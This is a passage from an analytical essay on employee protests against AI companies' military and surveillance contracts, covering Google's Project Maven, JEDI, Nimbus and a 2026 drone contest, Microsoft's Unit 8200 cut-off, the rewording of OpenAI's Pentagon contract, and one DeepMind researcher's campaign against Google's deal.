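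By May nearly 4,000 people had signed a petition to cancel the contract, and the total later passed 4,000. The signatories made up roughly 5 per cent of the workforce of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had about 85,000 employees at the time. Most reports said about a dozen employees resigned, although Kelleher (2018) wrote of dozens in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Outside the company, academics published a letter of support and the Tech Workers Coalition started its own petition.

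In May, Gizmodo wrote that the protest seemed to have done little to sway Google. Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reported that on 1 June Greene told her staff the contract would end when it ran out in March 2019 and that "there will be no follow-on to Maven". That afternoon, the petition's signatories received an email celebrating the news and urging them to watch the AI principles Google was about to publish, so that management could not cut them out of the process.

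Those principles came out on 7 June. Google listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

- technology likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweigh the risks;
- weapons, or other technology whose principal purpose is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
- surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms";
- technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

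In the same document Google promised to keep working with the armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue. The petition had asked Google to give up "warfare technology" entirely. The principles might not have excluded Maven, since Google could have argued that the principal purpose of software that labels objects in a video is to save analysts' time. They were closer to the position of Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018), he was content to sell the military services such as Gmail but had reservations about AI for autonomous weapons.

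Still, the Maven protest reached level 4 on the scale of influence used here, because Google dropped a contract that its cloud division had wanted to expand. No other explanation for the decision has much support. Google lost little existing revenue but gave up its hopes of a far larger business.

### JEDI

Google's next withdrawal is harder to credit to staff. The Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, or JEDI, was a plan to move most of the Pentagon's computing to a single company's cloud, for up to $10 billion over ten years. *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract* (Detrick, 2018) reported that Google dropped out on 8 October 2018, four days before bids were due. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles, and that parts of the contract required government certifications it didn't have. It also said it would have bid for some of the work if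 the Pentagon had been willing to divide it.

Google was already unlikely to win the JEDI contract before anyone signed a petition, because Microsoft and others had far more experience with the older systems that government agencies run. Amazon was the presumed winner. A company that expects to lose has an obvious reason to withdraw and cite its principles. The trade publication DCD reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had secretly visited the Pentagon in late September to smooth relations, so Google's leaders had evidently not turned against military customers. Google was also planning a censored search engine for China, which DCD thought would probably break several of the same principles.

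The protest may have contributed indirectly. A senior defence official had already described Google's internal doubts as "baggage" that made it a less attractive partner. During Maven, the Pentagon was also speeding up a certification of the kind Google later said it lacked, though nobody has shown that leaving Maven delayed the certification.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit similar to the US National Security Agency. The unit had used Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Gaza and the West Bank. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, which carries The Guardian's report, says the archive held up to 8,000 terabytes and was stored in a Dutch data centre. The project followed a 2021 meeting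 between Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the unit's commander.

Employees had been protesting against Microsoft's work for the Israeli military well before this. The group No Azure for Apartheid wanted the company to end all ties with Israel's armed forces, and more than 2,000 employees signed a petition calling for this, according to Arab News' *Fired employees accuse Microsoft of complicity in Gaza genocide* (2025). That is about 1 per cent of Microsoft's workforce. In May 2025 Microsoft (2025) responded to concerns from staff and the public with the results of an internal review and fact-finding by an outside firm. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and found no evidence that anyone had used Azure to harm people or had broken the terms of service. Microsoft admitted it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own machines.

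At that point the protesters had won only a review. On 6 August The Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, published specific allegations about the stored calls. Nine days later Microsoft announced a formal investigation by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled the services.

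In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) gave most of the credit to The Guardian, which he thanked because some of its sources were outside Microsoft and "had information we could not access". He said the investigators had worked from Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements and internal messages, and had not looked at the customer's files. These records supported parts of the story, including the unit's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands.

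But in late August, a month before the announcement, Microsoft fired four employees who had taken part in protests on company property. The National's *Microsoft fires four workers after protests against its ties to Israel* (2025) reported that two of them had joined a sit-in at Smith's office.

The order of events suggests that the press investigation was necessary and that staff protest alone was not enough, since Microsoft had faced the same campaign in May and cleared itself. It is less certain that the newspaper's reporting would have been enough without the campaign. Investors were also pressing Microsoft, and Smith addressed his announcement to employees, many of whom he knew cared about the subject. Staff protest may have made the article harder to ignore. Some of the newspaper's sources may also have worked at Microsoft, since Smith said only that its reports relied "in part" on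 people outside the company.

Microsoft kept the rest of its business with Israel's defence ministry, including cybersecurity, so the protesters got only a fraction of what they had asked for. They may still have gained something that helps in later disputes. Edelson (2026), in *אחרי הסערה סביב צה"ל ו-8200* on the Israeli news site ynet, reports that in June 2026 the company said it would apply stricter human rights checks to security customers worldwide and open new channels for employees to report concerns.

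### The 2026 drone contest

Early in 2026 Google entered a $100 million Pentagon prize contest for software that would turn a commander's spoken words, such as "left", into instructions for a swarm of drones. Google's entry was successful, but on 11 February the company told the government it was withdrawing. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported that the decision followed an internal ethics review, though Google officially blamed a lack of "resourcing".

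Very little else about the review is public. Bloomberg's reporters saw records that refer to it but did not report who carried it out, what it concluded or whether it led Google to withdraw. A Google spokesperson said the company wanted to concentrate on projects where its models were most effective, and did not address questions about the review. UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, which reprints a longer version of Bloomberg's report, adds that several employees who worked on the entry were disappointed.

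There is no sign that a staff protest led to the withdrawal, although The Next Web compares it with Maven. Google's entry in the contest became public only in late April, and the staff letter against classified work came more than two months after the company had withdrawn. If safety or ethics staff stopped the project, they did so through an internal procedure, without a campaign. That would be a success at level 4 and would show that a review process can work without publicity. The evidence so far shows only that a review took place before the withdrawal.

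The later stages of the contest were to cover "target-related awareness and sharing" and "launch to termination", which made the purpose of the work clear. Even so, companies with safety commitments judged it differently. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that Anthropic submitted a proposal while it was arguing with the Pentagon over its red lines. Anthropic thought the entry was consistent with those red lines, but the Pentagon didn't select it.

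Google later signed its classified contract, in April. Its spokesperson defended the deal by distinguishing between giving the Pentagon access to existing models and developing special ones for it. The drone software would have counted as special development.

### Protests that failed

Under Project Nimbus, a contract signed in 2021 and worth about $1.2 billion, Google and Amazon provide cloud services to the Israeli government. Biddle describes it as supplying AI tools to Israel's military and its leading weapons manufacturers. Google employees campaigned against the contract for years, and in April 2024 some of them held sit-ins at company offices in New York and California. Google responded by firing about 50 employees, as mentioned earlier, and kept the contract.

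The following month, nearly 200 DeepMind staff, about 5 per cent of the division, signed an internal letter asking its leaders to end military customers' access to DeepMind's technology and to set up a body to prevent such use in future. They appealed to the company's AI principles. Google kept its military customers, and within nine months it removed the passages on weapons and surveillance from the principles.

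Nimbus did influence some individuals. Sofia Liguori first questioned her role at DeepMind because of it. But her resignation in October 2026, two and a half years after the sit-ins, put no pressure on the original decision.

### What the successes have in common

The table compares the six cases. The staff percentages are rough because they are the number of signatures divided by the approximate size of the workforce at the time.

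| Case | Size of contract | Visibility of the use | Staff involved | Outside publicity | Rival suppliers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven, 2018 | $9m to $15m, with hopes of $250m a year | High: labelling drone video | Over 4,000 signatures (5%), about a dozen resignations | Heavy | Amazon had competed | Google let the contract lapse |
| JEDI, 2018 | Up to $10bn over ten years | Low: general cloud computing | Some Maven protesters opposed further Pentagon contracts | Heavy | Amazon was the favourite | Google did not bid |
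| Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025 | Undisclosed; part of a larger account | Low until the press investigation | Over 2,000 signatures (1%), sit-ins | Heavy | Amazon, reportedly | Microsoft disabled some services and kept the rest |
| Drone contest, 2026 | Share of a $100m prize | High: voice control of drone swarms | No known protest | None before the withdrawal | OpenAI, Palantir and xAI | Google withdrew |
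| Nimbus, 2021 to 2024 | About $1.2bn, shared with Amazon | Low: general cloud services with many users | Repeated petitions, sit-ins | Heavy | Amazon, already a partner | Google kept the contract and fired about 50 people |
| DeepMind letter, 2024 | Several contracts | Low | Nearly 200 signatures (5%) | Little at first | Several cloud companies | Google kept the contracts |

The successful protests did not consistently involve a larger share of staff than the failed ones. About 5 per cent signed at both Google in 2018 and DeepMind in 2024, with opposite results, and Microsoft acted when only 1 per cent had signed. Publicity doesn't explain the difference either, because the protests against Nimbus failed despite receiving plenty of it.

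A better guide is how specific the disputed use was by the time the company dropped the work. With Maven, the stored phone calls and the drone swarm, people could in each case say in one sentence what the company itself was helping to do. Nimbus and the contracts in the DeepMind letter were for general services with many users, so management could say that the objectionable use was somebody else's or hadn't happened.

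The companies could also leave without losing much. Google let Maven expire, did not bid for JEDI, and dropped out of a contest it had not yet won. Microsoft had to interrupt a service that was already running, but it could cite a breach of its own terms and keep the customer. No company in these four cases cancelled a large, profitable contract because its employees disapproved. There are also no reports that the customer threatened to punish the company for leaving, as the Pentagon later punished Anthropic.

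Six cases are too few to prove much, and five of them come from one company. JEDI also fits the pattern poorly because the disputed use was vague, which is another reason to doubt that staff objections decided the outcome.

### What the customers did next

The work usually continued after a company dropped a contract. A month after the news of Maven broke, the Pentagon gave the project another $100 million. In early 2019 Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, told staff, without naming it, that another technology company would take over Google's part. In his email, which The Intercept (2019) obtained, he also said the new contractor would run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud service. Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the arrangement.

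Google had stopped building Maven's image recognition but was still renting out computers for the project. The distinction between custom work and general services was already in use in 2019, before Google used it to defend its classified contract in 2026. Maven continued and grew, and Palantir later became its best-known supplier.

Unit 8200 appears to have moved its archive out of the Netherlands within days of The Guardian's article, about seven weeks before Microsoft announced the cut-off. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to put the data on Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not comment. According to Lawfare, the episode shows that technology companies have a new practical power to limit a state's surveillance with "kill switches". The power is real, but a customer warned by press coverage can copy its files before a company cuts off access. OpenAI, Palantir and xAI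 were among the companies selected to compete in the drone contest.

None of these withdrawals is known to have changed what the government does (level 5). The Maven protest did make Google wary of American defence projects for years afterwards.

### Why staff have less leverage than in 2018

The AI principles were the Maven protesters' most durable gain, but Google rewrote them on 4 February 2025. DCD reported that the pledges on weapons and surveillance were gone. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that this happened weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. Google announced the change partway through a post about its annual responsibility report, *Responsible AI*. The post's two main reasons are that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people and that democracies should lead in a global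 competition to develop it.

Google has replaced its list of banned applications with a promise to weigh whether benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks" and to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. In 2018 it applied a similar balancing test only to the general category of harmful technology, and the ban on weapons had no such exception. An employee who objected to a project in 2019 could quote a published rule and ask why the project didn't break it. Since 2025, employees who object have had to argue that executives weighed the risks badly, often without having seen the contract themselves. The post keeps one useful question from the old principles, which is whether a project needs custom research or relies on widely available technology. That distinction may help explain why Google left the drone contest but still signed the classified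 deal.

Staff also now find it harder to learn about a contract and organise against it. News of Maven spread on an internal mailing list, and Google has since closed many of those lists. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the closest thing to an official explanation of the classified contract in 2026 was a memo about "responsible AI" and military partnerships, which did not explicitly acknowledge the deal. About a thousand employees signed that year's letter, roughly half of one per cent of staff, compared with about 5 per cent in 2018, when the company had fewer than half as many employees.

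Besides being wary of layoffs, staff have little experience of organising. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan this was because the industry had treated them so generously. She thinks companies now want to shift spending from staff to AI, which they believe may even replace engineers. The DeepMind researcher similarly said that as automation reduces headcounts, employees find it harder to mount the kind of opposition that ended Google's part in Maven. Threatening to leave puts less pressure on an employer that was already hoping to shrink the team.

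The opposite is arguably true, at least for the few top researchers whose pay suggests they have become harder to replace. An executive might ignore a thousand signatures from across the company but still worry about losing ten people from the team that trains its main model. Seniority may have mattered in 2018 too, since the final principles closely matched Dean's views.

Nobody has yet shown that a threat to resign by a handful of top researchers can stop a military contract. None of the withdrawals in the table is reported to have followed one. Such a threat also depends on very few people, who have a lot of money and access to lose, and a chief executive can speak to them one at a time. If three researchers out of ten accept a private assurance, the threat is much weaker, whereas the Maven petition could have lost a hundred signatories without anyone noticing.

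## How OpenAI's Pentagon contract was reworded in March 2026

OpenAI signed its deal for classified networks on Friday 27 February 2026 and announced new wording for it the following Monday. Its employees objected publicly over that weekend, but customers and lawyers were also complaining, and the Pentagon had its own reasons to agree to the change. The episode therefore does not prove that staff can change a military contract, though people often treat it as proof.

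### From Altman's memo to the deal

Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) quotes a memo that Sam Altman sent his staff on the evening of Thursday 26 February, the day before Anthropic's deadline. Altman ruled out mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons, and wanted humans to stay involved in high-stakes automated decisions. He also wanted a classified contract for OpenAI, covering every use except those unlawful or unsuited to the cloud. He said he had held some meetings about it and would hold more the next day "with our safety teams before we decide what to do".

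That remark is the best public sign that safety researchers had a say before the signing, but the company may already have settled the main point. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that Altman contacted Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, one day after the 24 February ultimatum to Anthropic. Within 24 hours, the two sides had a framework in which OpenAI accepted "all lawful use". That framework dates from about the same time as the memo, so any safety researchers who met on Friday were probably discussing safeguards for a permission that OpenAI had already granted in outline.

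Meanwhile, employees at OpenAI and Google were signing a joint open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". It asked the leaders of both companies to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for "domestic mass surveillance and autonomously killing people without human oversight". The Decoder's early count listed nearly 50 signatories from OpenAI and 175 from Google. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* put the total at over 450, almost 400 of them from Google. According to Gizmodo, 96 OpenAI employees had signed before their company announced its deal with the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) reported close to 900 signatories on 10 March, and the total later passed 1,000. Google employees made up the great majority throughout.

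*OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Altman told staff at an all-hands meeting on Friday afternoon that a deal was emerging. He said the government would let OpenAI build its own safety stack, would not force the company to make a model do something the model had refused to do, and was willing to put OpenAI's red lines in the contract. Sasha Baker, the head of national security policy, and Katrina Mulligan, who led national security partnerships, also spoke. One of them said that Anthropic's relationship with the government had broken down because Dario Amodei had offended the Pentagon's leaders, partly through his blog posts.

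Staff heard that foreign surveillance had been the hardest part of the deal for OpenAI's leaders. They worried that AI-driven surveillance could threaten democracy, but seemed to accept that security officials need to spy abroad to do their jobs. A few hours later Altman announced on X that OpenAI and the Pentagon had an agreement.

### The weekend's objections

On Saturday OpenAI published extracts from the contract. Staff had heard at the meeting that the contract would rule out using AI to power autonomous weapons, but the published text ruled this out only where the law or the Pentagon's own policy already required human control.

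Leo Gao, who works on alignment at OpenAI, wrote on X that the company had agreed to "all lawful purposes" and then added "window dressing" to suggest there were further limits. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) describes how Altman, Mulligan and the safety researcher Boaz Barak answered questions on X that weekend. Altman admitted that the deal "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good". On Monday morning Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, posted that he personally didn't think the deal "was worth it", and nearly 500,000 people viewed the post.

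Opinion inside the company was mixed. One employee told Gold (*Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal*) that many colleagues "really respect" Anthropic for standing up to the Pentagon. Many also thought OpenAI should support the government in its competition with China, and they objected mainly because they felt the deal was rushed and poorly explained. Others were annoyed that people treated Anthropic as heroic when it had worked with the Pentagon and Palantir for years with little scrutiny.

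Altman announced the new wording on Monday, 2 March, in a message to employees that he also posted on X. He wrote that the company "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he had approached Michael to rework the contract, and that the two sides had agreed on the new language but not yet signed it.

Jasmine Wang, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, responded that she wanted "independent legal counsel" to analyse the new language. She later reposted legal analyses from both sides, including criticism of the clauses as "weasel language". Her request was sensible, because a clause that looks strong can be weakened by a definition or a section on remedies elsewhere in the contract. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that other OpenAI staff and outside analysts wanted independent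 lawyers to read the whole contract and share their conclusions with worried employees. OpenAI has not said that it agreed to this.

### The wording before and after

OpenAI described the new clauses as additions, so the original text presumably still applies alongside them.

| Subject | Text published on 28 February | Added on 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | "All lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols | Nothing |
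| Monitoring Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information", so far as the listed laws require | OpenAI's models "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance", "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Data bought from brokers | Not mentioned | The ban includes "the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information" |
| Intelligence work | Handling of private information must comply with listed laws and have a defined foreign intelligence purpose | The Pentagon "affirmed" that agencies such as the NSA will not use the service without a new agreement |
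| Domestic law enforcement | Barred, except as the Posse Comitatus Act (which limits the use of troops as police) and other laws permit | Nothing |
| Autonomous weapons | The system may not "independently direct" them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | Nothing |
| Other high-stakes decisions | The system may not take those that need human approval under the same rules | Nothing |

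The words "unconstrained" and "private" weakened the original surveillance clause. Officials could describe monitoring under almost any internal rule as constrained. Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026) noted that the clause did not cover public information, which critics took to include the location, browsing and financial records that agencies can legally buy from data brokers. Anthropic had asked for an explicit ban on collecting Americans' public information in bulk, and the Pentagon had refused.

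The main improvement in the added text is that it directly addresses purchased data. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency had already bought access to Americans' phone locations without a warrant, with its lawyers' approval. Over the weekend Mulligan had said, "We can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets." The new clause can't stop such purchases either, but it forbids officials to use OpenAI's models to deliberately surveil Americans with such data.

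"Consistent with applicable laws" is harder to interpret. It may only mean that the ban agrees with the law, but a government lawyer could argue that the ban covers only what the law already forbids. In that case the sentence adds no new restriction. The laws it names, including the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, permit some surveillance that most people would consider domestic.

The word "intentionally" leaves room for what intelligence agencies call incidental collection. If an agency targets a foreigner abroad and gathers his messages, including those exchanged with Americans, it can say that it intended to collect only the foreigner's communications. The government has long maintained that acquiring Americans' communications this way is legal. A former Pentagon official who worked on military AI told The Intercept that the word was "the get out of jail free card". The article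 compares it with 2013 Senate testimony by James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, that the NSA did "not wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden a few months later showed that it routinely did.

The second added sentence, which begins "For the avoidance of doubt, the Department understands", gives the Pentagon's interpretation of the first. It would help OpenAI in a dispute, because the Pentagon could hardly claim that nobody had thought about purchased data. A plain prohibition would have been stronger. The sentence also applies only to "deliberate" conduct, and the published extracts don't define "tracking", "surveillance" or "monitoring". "Tracking" clearly covers an analyst following one person's phone for a month, but it less clearly covers a single query about who visited a particular mosque last Friday.

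The clauses OpenAI quoted do not mention the exclusion of the NSA. Altman said only that the Pentagon had "affirmed" it, and that serving such agencies would require "a follow-on modification" to the contract. Mulligan said the exclusion also covered the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. When someone on X pressed her for the text, she said she was not "obligated to share contract language". She also said she would want to work with the NSA if the right safeguards were in place.

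Excluding specific agencies may also miss closely related units. Poulson found that OpenAI had an active $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, when it announced the assurance. Paul Nakasone, who now sits on OpenAI's board, used to run both Cyber Command and the NSA. The contract does not necessarily contradict the assurance, because Cyber Command is a military command and not an intelligence agency, but Cyber Command and the NSA are closer than the assurance might suggest.

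### What lawyers made of it

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI gave the most favourable assessment, calling the new text "a significant improvement over the previous language with respect to surveillance". He had been fairer to the original than many critics, since he thought it seemed to hold the Pentagon to existing interpretations of surveillance law. But he said nobody could tell how firm the limits were without reading the entire contract.

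Brad Carson, a former general counsel and under secretary of the Army, thought the new language was "no guardrail at all". He doubted that the Pentagon would count it as surveillance if officials used a model to compile dossiers on private citizens from federal and commercial databases. He also didn't believe that the contract excluded the NSA, because an exclusion would keep OpenAI's tools out of urgent intelligence work, such as work on the war with Iran. Carson is not neutral, since he co-founded a political fundraising group that gets some of its money from Anthropic, but his argument about how the Pentagon defines surveillance doesn't depend on his motives.

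Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, said OpenAI could clear up the matter only by releasing the contract. He suggested the company might know its red lines were "fake", or might understand the contract differently from the Pentagon. OpenAI says government rules prevent it from publishing the full text because the contract is for a classified system.

Lawyers also disagreed about whether the contract would hold the Pentagon to the laws of February 2026 if those laws changed. OpenAI says it would, because the text refers to the laws and policies as they stand today. Mulligan made the same argument on X. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* argues that contract law does not usually work that way, whatever the company intended. After the amendment, Tech Policy Press asked what OpenAI thinks "mass domestic surveillance" means and whether it believes current law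 permits any.

Bullock and Carson could both be right. The March text is better than the February text, but it would still be a poor defence against officials determined to get round it. It may be more useful inside OpenAI than in court, because a researcher who sets the filters can now treat a search through purchased location records as forbidden and cite the contract if a military user complains.

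### What did not change on weapons

Gold and Bullock both pointed out that the added text does not mention autonomous weapons. The original restriction on them applies only where a law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. It also cites a January 2023 Pentagon directive that calls for rigorous testing of autonomous systems before deployment. Bullock observed that the Pentagon can change its own policies at any time, and he did not think the published language required it to follow the current ones forever.

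OpenAI relies more on engineering than on the contract to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons. It argues that such a weapon needs a model on board, so its cloud-only deployment rules this use out. That is a real obstacle for a drone that has to work without a radio link, but less of one for a system that stays connected, or for command-centre software that selects targets for other machines to attack. Whether a human is properly in control is also open to argument. Sarah Shoker, who used to research geopolitics at OpenAI, wrote that the defence industry has no consensus on what adequate supervision means in practice.

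### Why OpenAI asked for new wording

The evidence that staff pressure influenced the rewording comes mostly from how leadership behaved. Altman addressed his explanation to employees, and Kahn thought some of the executives' weekend campaign on X was meant to calm them. On Tuesday 3 March, Altman held another all-hands meeting and again called the rush a mistake. But employees had complained about weapons as well as surveillance, and the new wording addressed only surveillance. No one has reported that a group of researchers threatened to leave.

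OpenAI may have reworded the contract quickly because it was losing customers. A campaign was urging people to give up ChatGPT, and some were already switching to Claude. The loss of customers is a less convincing explanation for the wording itself, since hardly anyone who cancels a chatbot subscription has an opinion on data brokers.

The new wording matches the outside legal criticism much more closely. By Sunday critics had pointed out that the contract did not cover commercially available data, and on Monday OpenAI announced a clause that did. Staff may still have influenced the change, because employees were reading the same critics and repeating their points. The researcher Noam Brown publicly agreed that the first version had left too many questions open, particularly about new forms of surveillance that AI makes possible.

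Altman might also have wanted the clause all along. He had named mass surveillance as a red line before the deal, and OpenAI says the Pentagon shared its aim throughout. But Mulligan said the company couldn't protect against purchases of data, defending the gap as unavoidable two days before OpenAI moved to close it. Leadership may still have asked for the clause earlier, failed to get it, and tried again once the public dispute had strengthened its position.

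The Pentagon had reasons to accept the new wording. Axios reported that the agreement appeared to be in danger unless someone addressed the surveillance concerns, and the department needed a replacement for Claude. An official also used the new wording to argue that the quarrel with Anthropic "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". It was convenient for the Pentagon to give a cooperative supplier something close to what it had refused Anthropic, particularly because the wording was so flexible.

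Dated contract drafts would be the best evidence for choosing between these explanations. If OpenAI proposed a clause on purchased data before 27 February and the Pentagon removed it, leadership's own aims would deserve more of the credit. If the clause first appears on 1 or 2 March, OpenAI was probably responding to criticism. Altman's messages to Michael might show which critics he had in mind, and internal records might show whether he had seen cancellation figures or resignation threats before he wrote. On present evidence, outside lawyers most likely supplied the substance of the change, while staff and customers made it urgent.

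### Who had read the contract

There is no public evidence that any safety researcher read the full contract or took part in the talks before OpenAI signed. Altman planned to meet the safety teams on the Friday, but no one has said what they discussed or whether the teams saw a draft. Barak publicly defended the deal only after it was signed. Brown knew at least part of the contract's scope second-hand. Fortune (2026) reported that he cited Mulligan for the claim that it did not cover intelligence work under Title 50, the part of US law that governs most CIA and NSA activities.

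Policy staff were closer to the negotiations. Mulligan spoke of what "we pursued in our negotiations" and said OpenAI had required the Pentagon to name the relevant laws in the contract.

Safety researchers may have contributed indirectly. Just before the deal, a source told Axios that OpenAI wanted to continue strengthening its monitoring, have researchers with security clearances track how the military used its models, and keep those models off devices in the field. These sound like proposals from people who work on safety, but OpenAI hasn't said who made them.

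### Kalinowski's resignation

Caitlin Kalinowski resigned from OpenAI in the week after the amendment. She had joined from Meta in 2024 to oversee hardware in the robotics division, according to The American Bazaar (2026), and was not a safety researcher. NPR's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) quotes her as saying that AI has an important role in national security, but that surveillance without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" deserved more deliberation.

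Kalinowski did not blame Altman personally and said she had "deep respect" for him and the team. In a later post, quoted in The Nightly's *OpenAI hardware chief Caitlin Kalinowski resigns over Pentagon AI deal*, she objected that OpenAI had announced the deal "without the guardrails defined", which she called a governance concern. OpenAI replied that the agreement created "a workable path" for national security work and made its red lines clear. Her resignation came too late to explain the amendment, and OpenAI announced no further contract changes in response.

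### What happened after March

OpenAI said in March that the Pentagon would set up a working group of its own policy and operational staff and leaders from AI labs and cloud companies. The group could give policy staff another way to raise concerns, though OpenAI didn't describe any power it would have over contracts.

Contract records released in September 2026 added some detail about the weeks before the deal. The Intercept's report on the disputed phrase "minimal refusal rates" describes a separate document, dated 6 February and signed by both sides, which indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of its 2025 contract. Contract changes were therefore under way almost three weeks before Altman's memo, when most employees had no reason to be watching. The 27 February version keeps the disputed document's heading on the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models",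 but the government blacked out everything beneath it.

It is unclear what became of the March clauses. The latest OpenAI contract document that The Intercept described dates from 27 February, before the rewording. In response to The Intercept's wider report on the records, an OpenAI spokesman said the signed agreement reflected all three of the company's red lines, but the company did not provide the full contract. There is no public record of a later rewording, or of OpenAI giving safety researchers a formal say over future contracts.

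OpenAI's employees therefore reached level 2, a change in the wording, but share the credit with outside lawyers and customers. The signatories of the open letter had wanted their company to refuse the Pentagon's terms, which would have been level 4. The contract also provides for a safety stack and cleared researchers, who might serve as a check on use, which is level 3, but OpenAI had negotiated both before the weekend's protests began.

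## A safety researcher's attempt to stop Google's Pentagon contract

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, spent two months trying to keep Google from signing its Pentagon contract, whereas OpenAI's employees argued about a contract their company had already signed. Turner's essay *Why I left Google DeepMind* is the most detailed first-hand account available of an attempt to stop such a contract. He wrote it after he had failed and resigned, so it needs checking against other sources where they exist.

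### Why Turner bet on one person

Turner's effort began with Google's work for the US Department of Homeland Security, whose officers killed at least two people in January 2026. He learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved, and he wanted it to stop. Google had already ignored a large petition on the subject, and he suspected that its executives had learned to wait out petitions, strikes and sit-ins. He didn't think they would care much if 100 research engineers left.

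He thought they might care about ten. He believed that a few people who are very hard to replace drive most of an AI lab's progress, so a company will give up more to keep them than to satisfy a thousand others. He then narrowed the list to one person, Jeff Dean, who was Google's 30th employee and had developed some of its key algorithms. By 2026 Dean was chief scientist and one of the leaders of Gemini, Google's main AI model. He had also publicly called one of the January killings "absolutely shameful."

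Turner also preferred one person to ten because a chief executive can split a group. He imagined Google offering its most senior dissenters $15 million each to stay, leaving the others unsure who was still committed. But relying on one person made the whole plan depend on what Dean was willing to do, and Turner hardly knew him.

Turner could appeal to a pledge on lethal autonomous weapons that Dean had signed in 2018. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, organised the pledge, and signers promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons. DeepMind signed as an organisation, which GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind* also records. All its co-founders signed, including Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and so did Raia Hadsell and Jay Yagnik, two other senior people now at Google. Turner reasoned that he would not have to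 talk Dean into resigning over a contract without limits on weapons, because Dean had in a sense agreed to do so eight years before.

That reading of the pledge is debatable. Nobody enforces the pledge, and it is unclear whether a person "supports" a weapon by building a general-purpose model that an army may later use in one. A DeepMind researcher who opposed the contract told Nolan that models like Gemini are still too slow and large to run on something like a drone. He worried more about the precedent for later models. Turner answers that Google was going to supply its best AI to a military that openly wants autonomous weapons, while giving up the power to restrict its use. He objects to signers who keep the pledge and say nothing, but he doesn't insist that every signer had to leave. They could also explain how staying fits the pledge, or say that they no longer hold it.

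### Posts, a petition and a court brief

On 9 February Turner wrote to Dean, whom he had never met, about the homeland security contracts. Dean suggested he email three chief executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Thomas Kurian of Google Cloud. None of them replied. Turner then asked Dean for a lunch, and Dean agreed to one a few weeks later.

Before it took place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic its ultimatum, and Turner shifted his focus to Google. He had read that Google was close to accepting "all lawful use" for classified work. If Google also refused, Anthropic would no longer be alone in refusing.

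Turner first looked for help outside the company. On 25 February, at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI in Paris, he asked two of the field's best-known scientists to speak up, hoping to influence the many DeepMind researchers who admire them. Yoshua Bengio's office told him that Bengio would not make a statement. Stuart Russell, who has campaigned against autonomous weapons for more than a decade, called the Pentagon's conduct an "extortion racket" in the closing session, and the organisers promised members a vote on a joint statement. According to Turner, neither the vote nor the statement followed.

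He got a quicker response inside Google. On 26 February he posted in a DeepMind discussion channel, asking the company to stand with Anthropic. He argued that the word "lawful" was less comforting than it sounded, because the Pentagon had claimed it was legal to kill more than 150 people off the coast of Venezuela. Over 125 colleagues responded with a heart emoji.

Turner believed that Google disapproved of organising in its large internal channels, so he noted who had reacted to a popular post with a heart and wrote to them privately about a petition. About 250 people in DeepMind and Google's research division signed it within a day or two. Google had made organising harder since Project Maven, but he could still find sympathisers through the post.

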